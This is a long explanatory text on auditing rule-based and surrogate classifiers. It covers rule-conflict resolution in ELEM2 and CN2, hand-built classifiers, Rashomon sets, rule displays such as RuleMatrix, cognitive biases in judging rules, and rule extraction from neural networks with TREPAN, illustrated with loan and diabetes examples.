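ELEM2 produces a rule set, so a new case may satisfy rules for different classes, or no rule at all. If the matching rules conflict, ELEM2 adds up their quality for each class and picks the class with the highest total. AQR, which Clark and Niblett (1989) describe in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, instead picks the most common class among the training cases that the conflicting rules cover.

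The choice of method can change the outcome. Suppose that a lender has 100 repaid loans and 100 defaults, and an applicant satisfies three rules:

| Rule | Repaid loans covered | Defaults covered | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repay | 30 | 5 | 2.10 |
| B: repay | 25 | 5 | 1.85 |
| C: default | 10 | 60 | 2.60 |

ELEM2's method scores "repay" at 3.95 and "default" at 2.60, so the applicant gets the loan, but AQR's method counts 65 repaid loans and 70 defaults, so the applicant is refused. Lindgren's *Methods for Rule Conflict Resolution* compares nine methods, so an auditor can't assume which one a classifier uses. ELEM2's sum also counts the same evidence twice if rules A and B describe nearly the same people in different words.

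When no rule fully matches an applicant, ELEM2 uses the rules that match in part. It calculates a reliability for each condition, much as it calculates a rule's quality, and multiplies the rule's quality by the share of its conditions' total reliability that comes from the conditions the applicant meets. Suppose a rule has a quality of 4, and an applicant meets two of its conditions, with reliabilities of 2 and 1, but fails the third, with a reliability of 1. The rule then adds 3/4 × 4 = 3 points to its class. ELEM2 assigns the applicant to the class with the most points.

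None of this appears in the rules. The program classifies an applicant who fits no rule by using a rule that the applicant nearly matches, but someone reading the rules might think that the applicant goes to a human. The auditor should therefore count the test cases that had matching rules for one class only, those that had conflicting rules and those that had none, and check the classifier's accuracy on each group. If 30% of the cases match no rule, the rules on the screen account for at most 70% of the decisions. Han's artificial data couldn't test either procedure, because his four rules cover every possible record and never contradict one another.

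### How other learners choose

CN2 produces a rule list, which avoids conflicts, and ends it with a visible fallback that predicts the most common class in the training data. At each step it uses entropy to find conditions that single out cases of any one class, whereas ELEM2 works through the classes in turn. CN2 keeps several of the best partial rules as it searches, so a condition that looks second-best at first can still end up in the rule. As in the loan list, each rule has to be read with those before it.

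CN2 also checks whether a rule's result could be due to chance. It compares the classes of the cases the rule covers with those expected from a random pick of the same size. The income rule would pass this test. All four cases it covers are defaulters, compared with the usual one in five, which gives a test value of 12.9. Chance alone produces a value above 10.8 less than once in 1,000 tries. But that figure applies to a rule proposed in advance, while a learner tries so many conditions that a few will pass by luck.

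Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, later replaced entropy with the Laplace estimate, which adds one imaginary case of each class before calculating accuracy. The income rule's accuracy drops from 100% to 5/6, or 83%, while the credit-history rule's drops only from 85% to 84%. Clark and Boswell also gave CN2 the option of producing unordered rules, which brings back the problem of conflicts.

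The Bayesian rule lists method starts with a pool of ready-made conditions and a stated preference for short lists, and samples many lists in proportion to how well they fit both the data and that preference. An auditor can see how often a doubtful rule appears in the sample. Other learners search for the list with the best balance of accuracy and length, and prove that no list built from the same conditions does better. Their search doesn't simply add conditions one at a time, so the auditor has to examine the pool of conditions and the penalty for length instead. The proof covers only the training data, so if phone applications predict default there, the best possible list may well include them.

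### Building the rules by hand

A person can also build the rules in place of the learning algorithm. Han's CVizT displays the records as a Table Lens, a spreadsheet that shows each value as a bar of matching length. The user sorts a column, draws a box around a range that seems to belong to one class, and can add ranges from other columns. In data on 214 pieces of glass, most headlamp glass has a mid-range barium content, and a box around those values gives a rule with an accuracy of about 96%. In DTViz, the user grows a decision tree by choosing which feature to split, where to split it and when to stop.

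Han trained five people, including himself, for 10 to 30 minutes. Each built a classifier with both programs for each of ten data sets. He then picked three of the five classifiers arbitrarily for each program and data set, and measured their accuracy on the same records the users had worked with. One data set contains 690 Australian applications for credit cards:

| Program | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Mean | Measured on |
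|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVizT | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 85.2% | The records used to build the rules |
| DTViz | 82.2% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 87.1% | The records used to build the tree |
| CViz (with ELEM2) | – | – | – | 86.5% | Records held back in cross-validation |

The trial shows that people can build a working classifier after very little training, but that the result depends heavily on who builds it. The CVizT users' results differed by 14 percentage points, even though they used the same program and the same applications. The full spread may be wider, since Han left out two of the five classifiers.

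Han also concludes that a good user can build better classifiers than ELEM2, but the trial can't show this. The users could see the answers to the cases they were scored on, while ELEM2 had to predict cases it hadn't seen. A user who drew a small box around every stray defaulter would do better on Han's measure and probably worse on new applications. One of the five users had also written the software.

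Five people rated how easy the programs were to understand, regardless of whether the results were correct. On average, they rated DTViz excellent, CVizT very good and CViz good. Han suggests that users didn't know the algorithms inside CViz, whereas CVizT let them make the rules themselves. As in the CViz trials, nobody had to find a wrong rule.

Han and Cercone argue in *Interactive Construction of Classification Rules* (2002) that building rules by hand lets users apply their preferences and their knowledge of the field. A user who remembers the restricted phone line can leave that feature out, but users can just as easily build in their own biases, such as a distrust of self-employed people.

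### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Han notes that even the same user may build a different classifier on a second attempt. An automatic learner returns one model, but usually many others would have been about as accurate. The models whose accuracy is close to the best form the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea to machine learning. Iin (2025), in *VAR*, reviews later work linking noisy data to large Rashomon sets. Researchers can now list the complete set for some kinds of decision tree, but they have only samples for rule lists.

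Seeing the whole set helps an auditor decide what to do about a suspicious rule. Deleting the phone rule made the loan list less accurate because nothing replaced it. Suppose the lender finds 500 decision trees whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best tree's, and 180 of them don't use the phone feature. The lender can switch to one of those 180 and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

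The set also shows how firm a decision is. If 300 of the 500 trees approve an applicant and 200 refuse, the outcome depends on which tree the lender installed. An auditor who looked only at that tree would find a clear rule for the decision but no sign that other, equally accurate trees disagree.

Reading 500 trees one by one is impractical, so several programs display them together. TimberTrek arranges decision trees in a sunburst, a chart of nested rings, and helps users compare which features the trees test at each depth. Iin's program, VAR, plots each model as a dot, positioned by two chosen features and coloured by a measure of performance. One of Iin's examples compares 152 models this way.

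Iin designed VAR after interviews with developers who wanted to know which models still work when some values are missing. A lender whose applicants often leave the housing question blank could use it to look for a tree that doesn't depend on housing. One of its two views shows models as dots and colours the space between them by interpolating from nearby models. No model exists in that space, so an auditor should rely on the dots.

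Someone still has to decide how close to the best model others must be to count, and which kinds of model to include. In a set of small trees, every tree may use the phone feature, while a set that allows slightly larger trees may contain dozens that don't. If every model in the set uses the phone feature, that only means nothing else in the old loans predicts default as well as that feature does.

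## Displaying and reading the finished rules

Once the lender has chosen a classifier, an auditor has to read its rules, and how they are displayed makes some faults much easier to notice than others. Han's rule for the bad class in his artificial data is a useful example because it combines two intervals with a choice of colours.

### One rule in five forms

As text, the rule is: IF 30 < Age <= 60 AND 1.5 < Score <= 3.5 AND Color is red or yellow THEN bad. The limits are exact, so a reader can tell that the age range includes 60 but not 30. The text doesn't show how many records the rule covers or how often it is right, unless someone adds those figures. In a long list, the same feature appears at a different place in each line, so it takes a while to find every rule that mentions Age.

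A decision table lists every combination of conditions with its outcome. If Age and Score have three intervals each and the colours form two groups, there are 18 combinations. Merging those that lead to the same outcome leaves six rows:

| Age | Score | Color | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | Any | Any | Good |
| Above 60 | Any | Any | Good |
| 30 to 60 | Up to 1.5 | Any | Good |
| 30 to 60 | Above 3.5 | Any | Good |
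| 30 to 60 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Blue or green | Good |
| 30 to 60 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Red or yellow | Bad |

In the full table, a gap in the rules would be a row without a class, and a conflict would be a row with two classes. The drawback is the table's size, since ten features with three intervals each would need 59,049 rows before merging.

A tree turns the rule into five yes/no questions. Is Age above 30? Is it at most 60? Is Score above 1.5? Is it at most 3.5? Is Color red or yellow? Five yeses lead to "bad", and any no leads straight to "good". This makes it easy to follow one person through the classifier. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, suggest that a tree also makes it clearer that all the conditions must hold together, though they admit that the evidence is limited. However, a tree can split a simple rule across several paths. One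 of Han's rules assigns every record that is neither red nor yellow to the good class, but in this tree a blue record can end at any of the five good leaves.

CViz draws the rule as a coloured strip across its parallel axes. After Han's cleaning, Age runs from 0 to 90 and Score from 0 to 5, so the strip covers the middle third of the Age axis (30 to 60) and the Score axis from 30% to 70% of its height (1.5 to 3.5). It then splits into two branches, one through red and one through yellow, which meet again at "bad". A redder strip means a more accurate rule, and a brighter strip means a lower-quality one.

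The strip's width shows how much of each feature's range the rule covers, but not how many records, so a broad strip may cover three people. In Han's drawing procedure, a strip runs directly from one condition to the next. The strip for a rule that mentions only Age would therefore cross the Score and Color axes on its way to the class, and a reader could easily mistake the crossings for conditions. Only the direction of the hatching distinguishes "red or yellow" from "neither red nor yellow", and the thesis defines the two directions one way at the start of the chapter and the opposite way later.

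The fifth form is a matrix with one row per rule and one column per feature. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, designed a program around it for people who know their own field but little about machine learning. It displays rule lists, which the program extracts from a classifier that has no readable rules. Han's four rules would look roughly like this:

| Age | Score | Color | Class |
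|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Red or yellow | Bad |
| Up to 30, or above 60 | | | Good |
| | Up to 1.5, or above 3.5 | | Good |
| | | Blue or green | Good |

RuleMatrix joins conditions only with "and", so each of these rows would probably become two. In the program, every filled cell contains a small histogram of the feature with a grey box over the range the condition allows. A coloured number at the end of the row gives the class and its probability.

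A flow diagram to the left of the matrix starts with all the records in one vertical band. At each rule, a branch carries off the records that the rule decides. The branch's width shows the number of records, and its colours show their classes. Any records left at the bottom go to the fallback. To the right of the matrix, a row of boxes shows the original classifier's predictions for each rule's records, with stripes marking the wrong ones.

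Unless the user changes a setting, the histograms include records that earlier rules have already matched, so a rule far down the list can look well supported when few records reach it. The auditor should check the width of the rule's branch, which shows how many do. The striped boxes don't show the true class of the misclassified records. Ming and colleagues had tried a design that did, but two graduate students found it confusing.

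### An order for reading the rules

The fallback, at the bottom of the list, is a sensible place to start. It is easy to overlook because it has no conditions, yet it decides most of the cases in the loan list. In a flow diagram, a faulty fallback appears as a wide band of mixed colours at the end, which means the learner ran out of rules while many defaulters remained. If the display has no fallback, the auditor should ask what the software does with a case that matches no rule.

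The auditor should next read the rules with the most support, because an error there affects the most people. For each condition, the auditor should ask why it would predict default and whether that reason will still hold next year. A rule can have good figures even when one of its conditions has no good reason to predict the outcome, as the phone rule does.

Faulty rules with little support usually look like the income rule, with a narrow interval, odd limits and perfect accuracy. Several such rules in a row suggest that the learner was covering stray cases one at a time.

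An auditor can find conditions that contradict domain knowledge by reading down the columns of a matrix instead of along its rows. If a higher income leads to "repay" in three rules and to "default" in a fourth, the fourth needs an explanation. A rule can be clear and still make no sense. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

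A strange rule isn't always wrong, though. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe rules that predict a city's quality of living. Users gave high ratings to a rule that cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule based on the number of companies in a city and the number of records made there. Both rules separated the cities well. An auditor who finds a rule like the second should look for an explanation before rejecting it.

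Some features stand in for a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. Suppose a rule predicts default for part-time workers, and women make up 40% of all applicants but 90% of the 50 people the rule covers. If sex isn't among the features, the display won't show this imbalance. The auditor has to add sex to the table for the audit and compare the share of women under each rule with their share among all applicants. A large difference doesn't prove discrimination, but the lender should be able to explain why part-time work matters once income is known.

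Finally, the auditor looks for gaps and overlaps. Gaps often lie at a boundary. If one rule covers incomes below 20,000 and another covers incomes above 20,000, neither applies to someone who earns exactly 20,000. Overlaps are harder to see. Two rules can apply to the same case only if their intervals overlap on every axis where both have a condition, so strips that overlap on one axis may still have no cases in common. Conversely, a rule that approves everyone under 30 and a rule that refuses the self-employed look unrelated because they use different features, yet both apply to a self-employed 25-year-old.

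### What filtering can hide

CViz users can hide rules below a chosen accuracy or quality and look at one class at a time. This makes a crowded chart easier to read, but it may hide an important rule. Han's Iris data produced eight rules, three of them for class 2. Setting the minimums to 90% accuracy and 85% quality hides one of those three. Someone who sees only that chart can't tell that a third rule also assigns flowers to class 2.

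In the artificial data, a user who asked for rules above 95% accuracy would see only rules for the good class, because the one rule for the bad class falls short of that.

Filtering can also keep the wrong rules. Here are the four lines of the loan list with their training accuracy and their quality by ELEM2's formula, with half a case added to each count:

| Line | Loans decided | Accuracy | Quality | Accuracy at least 85%, quality at least 3.5 |
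|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (credit history) | 100 | 85% | 3.82 | Shown |
| 2 (phone) | 40 | 80% | 2.93 | Hidden |
| 3 (income band) | 4 | 100% | 3.61 | Shown |
| 4 (fallback) | 656 | 94% | 4.39 | Shown |

The phone rule disappears while the income rule stays, even though the phone rule decides ten times as many loans. Each line of a rule list depends on the lines before it, so the reader also can't fully understand lines 3 and 4 without the phone rule.

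RuleMatrix handles this better because it collapses filtered rules into a visible group that users can expand. Ming and colleagues imagine a medical student who reads 12 rules extracted from a breast cancer classifier and collapses the last seven because few cases support them. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the classifier mostly does, but an auditor would have to expand those rules again.

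Filtering the cases instead of the rules can help an auditor find a fault. Ming and colleagues trained a neural network to identify diabetes from the records of 768 women of Pima heritage, and displayed 22 rules that approximated it. The rules suggested that younger patients with a lower body mass index were very likely to be healthy. The team therefore looked at older patients, and left out those with low or high blood sugar because the network had classified most of them correctly. Its accuracy was 62% on the remaining 74 patients, compared with 79% on all the training data. Two more filters left 62 patients and an accuracy of 56%, and in many of the errors the network had classed a patient with diabetes as healthy.

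Some of that drop was inevitable because the team had removed the easy patients. They still used what they learned to add 31 training records, repeating cases from the difficult group, and then trained the network ten times. Mean accuracy on the test data rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct answers among 192 patients. They didn't try adding 31 records chosen at random, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the inspection.

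### How well people understand the displays

The best way to display rules probably depends on what the reader has to do. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) summarizes studies that reached different results. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and lists of rules, and found that people performed best with tables. Vessey and Weber (1986) found structured IF-THEN-ELSE text better than trees or tables for finding the conditions that lead to an action, and Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found trees better than tables for decision support.

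Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment with 338 people from the United States and Britain, who read 18 rules about eight features. Each rule had at most three conditions. One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three saw the features aligned in columns, with the conditions shown as text, small graphics or both. Participants answered five scored questions about which outcome was most common among the rules that matched a given person, and five about which value was most common among the rules for a given outcome. Each question had three possible answers.

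After excluding people who didn't finish or who answered unusually fast or slowly, the team compared the aligned displays with ordinary text, on which each kind of question took about 40 seconds:

| Display | People | Outcome questions: time saved | Accuracy | Value questions: time saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73 | – | – | – | – |
| Aligned, text | 78 | 18.4 seconds | +3 points | 7.4 seconds | 0 |
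| Aligned, graphics | 75 | 19.4 seconds | +2 points | 11.5 seconds | −2 points |
| Aligned, both | 77 | 18.6 seconds | +2 points | 9.9 seconds | +1 point |

Alignment saved a lot of time, and graphics saved a little more on the value questions. The experiment was less informative about accuracy, because nearly everyone answered the outcome questions correctly with every display. It also didn't include unaligned graphics, so the benefit of graphics without columns is unknown.

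A shorter paper by the same team, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both say that aligned displays took slightly less effort. However, the shorter paper describes the effort scale as running from 1 (high effort) to 5 (low effort). On that scale, the lower scores for aligned displays would mean slightly more effort.

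In the pilot, when the rules used the real feature names from a diabetes data set, people answered from general knowledge and paid little attention to the display. Yuan and colleagues therefore renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. Auditors need general knowledge to spot a senseless rule, but it can also lead them to see the rule they expect instead of the one on the screen.

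Ming and colleagues tested RuleMatrix on nine people aged 22 to 30, six of them graduate students in computer science. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, each answered 12 questions about 20 rules that imitated a neural network for diabetes. There were two questions for each of six tasks, and so 18 answers per task:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose the text that matches a given row | 16 of 18 |
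| Say which of several rules is in the list | 18 of 18 |
| Find the rule that represents the network most reliably | 17 of 18 |
| Find the rule with the largest support | 17 of 18 |
| Find the rule under which the network is most likely to be wrong | 17 of 18 |
| Predict the network's output for a given patient | 18 of 18 |
| Name the rule used for that prediction | 17 of 18 |

The last two rows are parts of the same task. Participants took just under 15 minutes on average. They learned to read the matrix quickly, but no group used another display, so the test doesn't show that a matrix works better than a list or a tree.

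Both experiments measured comprehension, and participants never had to judge whether a rule was sensible. They could use the striped boxes to answer even the question about where the network was most likely to be wrong. A participant could get full marks by reading the phone rule and naming its support and accuracy, without wondering why phone applicants default.

### Common misreadings

People often read a later rule in a list as if it stood alone. Suppose that line 1 predicts default for everyone with a fair credit history, and line 2 predicts repayment for everyone with an income under 20,000. Line 2 applies only to low earners with a better credit history, but it looks absurd when read alone. If 36 of those 40 people repaid, and only 15 of the 60 low earners covered by line 1 did, line 2 is 90% accurate where it applies but would be right for only 51 of 100 if it applied to all low earners.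 In another study that Yuan and colleagues summarise, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) found that people interpreted rule sets faster and more accurately than rule lists.

A simpler mistake is to read an inequality backwards. Both wrong answers in RuleMatrix's text-matching task came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29", and three of the nine participants complained that the two were easy to confuse. Writing "x is above 29" or drawing the interval makes the mistake less likely.

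Readers can misunderstand even the word "and" in a rule. One RuleMatrix participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a row must hold. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues in which about a quarter of participants took "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to include everyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition widens the rule, when it actually narrows it. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by writing that a case "falls into all of the following groups simultaneously".

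Readers also confuse a rule with its converse. In the loan list, 85% of applicants with fair credit and a five-year term defaulted, but only 85 of the 160 defaulters, or 53%, had both characteristics. A reader who mixes up the two figures will think the rule catches 85% of defaults, when it misses nearly half. Kliegr and colleagues cite a study in which training in probability did not eliminate this confusion, so it is safer to print both figures beside the rule.

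### Biases in judging a rule

Kliegr and colleagues review 20 biases and related habits of thought that might affect how people judge rules. Their predictions come from general psychology and still need testing on people who read rules.

The most worrying bias for an audit is the tendency to give a high percentage too much weight relative to the number of cases behind it. In a well-known experiment, participants were asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one, where chance has more influence. An auditor may likewise trust the income rule, at 100%, more than the credit-history rule, at 85%. According to Kliegr and colleagues, people are most overconfident when the evidence is strong but there is little of it. A learner that overfits has much the same weakness, so adding a human reviewer may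 not correct it.

The usual remedy is to print counts, such as "4 of 4 loans" and "85 of 100 loans", instead of percentages. A 95% confidence interval also helps. It runs from about 40% to 100% for the income rule and from about 76% to 91% for the credit-history rule. Both intervals are still too optimistic, because the learner chose the rules for how well they did on these same loans.

The surrounding rules can also influence how people judge a rule. In a shopping experiment, 43% of people chose the more expensive of two microwave ovens. The share choosing that oven rose to 60% when a third was added that was clearly a worse deal than it. Kliegr and colleagues expect the same effect with rules, so a mediocre rule may look better when a lower filter threshold lets several worse ones appear beside it. Near-duplicates may also make a rule more convincing, since people tend to believe a statement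 more when they see it repeatedly.

What people read first also affects their judgment. In another experiment, 48% of people said they would buy a product when its description came before its price, and only 22% when the price came first. Shuffling the rules would spread this effect across them, but it would also change the meaning of a rule list. Two auditors could instead read the same list from opposite ends and compare their verdicts.

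Explaining a bias to people may not protect them from it. In a study of clinical judgments, training about the bias was the least effective of three remedies. The other two, taking notes and considering the opposite view, worked equally well. In another study, instructions to look for evidence on both sides reduced one-sided reasoning from 50% to 27.5%. An auditor could therefore write down the best reason for and against each rule before judging it.

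Some of these biases should make long rules more convincing. An extra condition can make a rule match the reader's mental picture more closely, and people tend to want more information even when it is useless. Other biases have the opposite effect, since a weak piece of evidence can make a strong one less persuasive. Machine learning researchers have commonly assumed that shorter rules are easier to interpret.

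Fürnkranz and colleagues tested how plausible people find short and long rules. They paired rules of different lengths that covered similar numbers of cases in four domains: mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of living in cities. Across five experiments, 390 paid online participants made nearly 3,000 judgments. The team found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four domains. Participants didn't have to check whether the rules were true, so the experiments measured only how convincing the rules sounded.

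If auditors react in the same way, an irrelevant extra condition won't make a rule look suspicious to them. To find such a condition, they can remove each condition in turn and check whether the rule's accuracy on the test cases falls.

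## Extracting readable rules from a classifier that has none

If the lender replaces its rule list with a neural network, the auditor has no rules to put in a matrix or a tree. The auditor can instead extract rules that behave much like the network and read those. The extracted rules are a surrogate, so the reliability of any conclusion about the network depends on how closely the rules match it.

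### Two routes to the rules

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) sorts rule-extraction methods by how they treat the network. Decompositional methods derive rules from its parts. Pedagogical methods run many cases through the network, the teacher, and fit a readable model, the student, to its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

A neural network consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and its output rises with the total. Suppose one unit adds 3 for a fair credit history, 2 for a five-year term and 2 for a phone application, and switches on when the total exceeds 4. Fair credit with either of the other two features gives 5, while a five-year term and a phone application without fair credit give 4. The unit therefore follows the rule "fair credit AND (five-year term OR phone)". A decompositional method finds such a rule for every unit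 and combines them into rules for the network's final output.

Real units seldom switch on so cleanly, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly, from eight for three yes/no features to more than a billion for 30. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), existing methods of this kind assume a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between the inputs and the output) and one particular type of unit. Craven and Shavlik write in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that methods that treat units as on/off switches typically produce far too many rules to understand.

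The teacher route avoids these restrictions because it needs only the network's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it even if the lender won't reveal the weights. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) rates the teacher route better than the decompositional route on running time, but *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) objects that it requires extensive training and doesn't use the structure the network has learned.

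### TREPAN

In 1988, Saito and Nakano tried to extract rules from a network's input-output behavior by searching for combinations of inputs that activate each output. Most later work derives from TREPAN, a program Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. It grows a decision tree from the network's outputs.

TREPAN first runs the training cases through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's outputs. It then looks for the test that best separates those outputs. An ordinary tree learner has fewer cases to work with further down the tree, so its lower branches often depend on a handful of records. TREPAN can generate new cases that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and use the network to label them. In the published trials, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

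It also decides which branch to extend next by calculating

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch with 40% reach and 95% fidelity has a priority of 0.02, while one with 10% reach and 60% fidelity has a priority of 0.04, so TREPAN extends the second branch first.

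Each test in the tree may take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree small. Craven and Shavlik limited the tree to 15 tests and tried the method on four tasks. Two of the tasks were finding promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene begins) and finding DNA regions that code for proteins. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, on the true classes.

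| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees predicted the true class better than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein coding, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155. Craven and Shavlik judged readability by counting tests and symbols, and did not have people read the trees.

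The network misclassified 9.4% of the promoter test cases. Because there are only two classes, the three percentages in that row imply that the tree and the network were both wrong on 3.8% of cases, so the tree repeated only about two-fifths of the network's errors. This makes the tree a better classifier than its fidelity suggests, but an auditor reading it to find out where the network goes wrong would miss most of the mistakes.

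TREPAN's made-up cases are another weakness. The program picks the value of each feature separately, so it can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. The tree then has to fit the network's outputs for these cases too.

### How RuleMatrix builds its list

The program behind the matrix display in the last section also learns from the classifier's predictions, but it produces a rule list. Ming and colleagues borrowed TREPAN's idea of sampling and changed how the samples are made.

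First, RuleMatrix estimates how the training data are distributed. It counts how often each complete combination of categories occurs. If 5% of past applicants had fair credit, a five-year term and a phone application, about 5% of the samples will too. For the numerical features, it uses a smooth curve around the values of the records with that combination. Drawing from this curve amounts to picking one of those past applicants and shifting each number by a random amount. The typical shift for a feature is

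h = σ × ((c + 2)/4 × n)^(−1/(c + 4))

where σ is the feature's standard deviation, c is the number of numerical features and n is the number of records.

RuleMatrix then draws as many samples as the user requests and labels them with the classifier. It cuts the numerical features into intervals and collects frequent combinations of conditions. Finally, a version of the Bayesian rule lists method chooses and orders rules from that pool.

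Because the program counts whole combinations, it can't pair categories that never occurred together in the training data. This avoids some of the impossible applicants that TREPAN generates, but it also reproduces any gaps in the data. If a payslip filter removed most self-employed applicants from the training data, the samples will contain hardly any, and the extracted rules may not show how the classifier treats them.

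The random shifts can hide a different fault, overfitting to a few training loans. With 800 loans, two numerical features and a standard deviation in income of 20,000, the typical shift is about 6,600. Suppose the network has learned something like the income rule, which covered four training loans in a band only 500 wide. The shifts scatter the samples based on those loans far outside the band, so the rule's conditions may be too rare to enter the pool. A surrogate can therefore omit the kind of overfitted detail that an auditor hopes to find, and lose at most about half a percentage point of fidelity on the training loans.

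### Measuring fidelity

Ming and colleagues define the fidelity of a rule list R to a classifier F on a set of cases X as

fidelity(R) = (1 ÷ size of X) × Σ [F(x) = R(x)]

The bracket equals 1 if the list and the classifier give case x the same class, and 0 otherwise. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true class, so if the two agree on 950 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 95%, even if both are wrong about 100 of them.

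The team tested the method on neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers and on a support vector machine, another type of classifier with no readable rules. Each figure is the mean of ten runs:

| Data set | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| Wine | 93.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| Iris | 96.3% | 97.9% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
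| Pima (diabetes) | 89.6% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Abalone | 88.5% | 88.6% | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Bank marketing | 96.4% | 92.1% | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Adult | 95.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 96.7% |

Mean fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. The number of layers made little difference on most of the data sets, but on the bank marketing data, fidelity was more than seven percentage points lower with four layers than with one.

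Ming and colleagues don't give a baseline, so these percentages are hard to judge. The lender's original rule list predicts "repay" for 656 of its 800 training loans. A surrogate that always predicts "repay" would therefore have 82% fidelity to the list on those loans, without showing which applicants the list rejects. Auditors should compare a surrogate's fidelity with the share of cases that receive the classifier's most common output.

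Ming and colleagues varied the number of samples from a quarter of the size of the training data to eight times its size on three of the data sets. Fidelity generally rose with the number of samples, but the rule lists also became much longer. They suggest starting with as many samples as training records, then adding more until fidelity is good enough or the list passes a limit such as 60 rules. They expect that a complicated classifier may require hundreds of rules for an acceptable match.

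### The diabetes network

Ming and colleagues' diabetes example from the last section shows how a surrogate can help an audit. The network had two layers of 20 units, and the 22 rules extracted from it had an overall fidelity of 91%. The first rule predicted diabetes for anyone with blood glucose above 176, which agrees with medical knowledge. The next four predicted good health with probabilities above 98%.

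The team used these rules to identify patients who were easy for the network to classify. Filtering them out left 62 patients, on whom the network was only 56% accurate. Retraining with extra copies of such cases raised mean test accuracy from 72.4% to 75.5%.

They also compared the best network from before the change (74.0% test accuracy) with the best one after it (78.6%) and called the difference significant. The later network classified nine more patients correctly. The comparison is weak because they chose the best networks by their accuracy on the test set itself. The highest of ten scores partly reflects luck with those particular patients, so it overstates how well the chosen network would do on others.

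The means are more reliable. Accuracy in the ten runs after the change had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If the earlier runs varied about as much, chance differences in training probably don't explain the 3.1-point rise in mean accuracy. But every run used the same 192 test patients, and another group might give a different result. The starting accuracy was also low. A program that declared every patient healthy would have scored 69.8%, because 134 of them were healthy.

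The evidence suggests only that the extra records helped on this test set. The team may not have needed a surrogate to find the difficult patients, because they could have looked for patterns in the network's errors directly. They said they were worried about patients with diabetes whom the network classified as healthy, but they reported only overall accuracy after retraining, so the network may still miss as many of those patients as before.

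### When high fidelity misleads

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them belong to a group that the classifier always refuses. A surrogate approves all 200 and matches the classifier on the other 9,800. Its overall fidelity is 98%, higher than any mean in RuleMatrix's table, but its fidelity on the group is 0%. An auditor who reads the surrogate's rules will conclude that the classifier treats these people like everyone else.

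RuleMatrix shows fidelity both overall and for each rule. It colours the figure for each rule green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. This helps if the errors are concentrated under a rule that covers few applicants. But if all 200 people fall under a rule that approves 5,000 applicants, that rule still has a fidelity of 96% and appears in green. The auditor therefore also needs the fidelity for each group.

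*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) audits four explanation methods on two kinds of classifier for gaps in fidelity between groups, and tests whether training the surrogate differently can narrow them. It also links these gaps to fairwashing, the practice of making an unfair classifier look fair. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) describes work by Aïvodji and colleagues, who deliberately built surrogates that were fairer than the classifier they imitated, though this made them less faithful to it. An auditor should therefore extract the rules independently instead of accepting a surrogate from the company under audit.

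To check the surrogate's fidelity within each group, the auditor must know who belongs to which group, and the lender may not have recorded this or may not be allowed to share it. Small groups also give uncertain results. If the surrogate and the classifier agree on 18 of 20 people, fidelity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Splitting 576 training patients by 22 rules and ten groups would leave fewer than three patients in each cell on average. The auditor can generate more cases and run them through the classifier, but these must resemble real members of the group. If fidelity is low, the surrogate needs more rules, which makes it harder to read.

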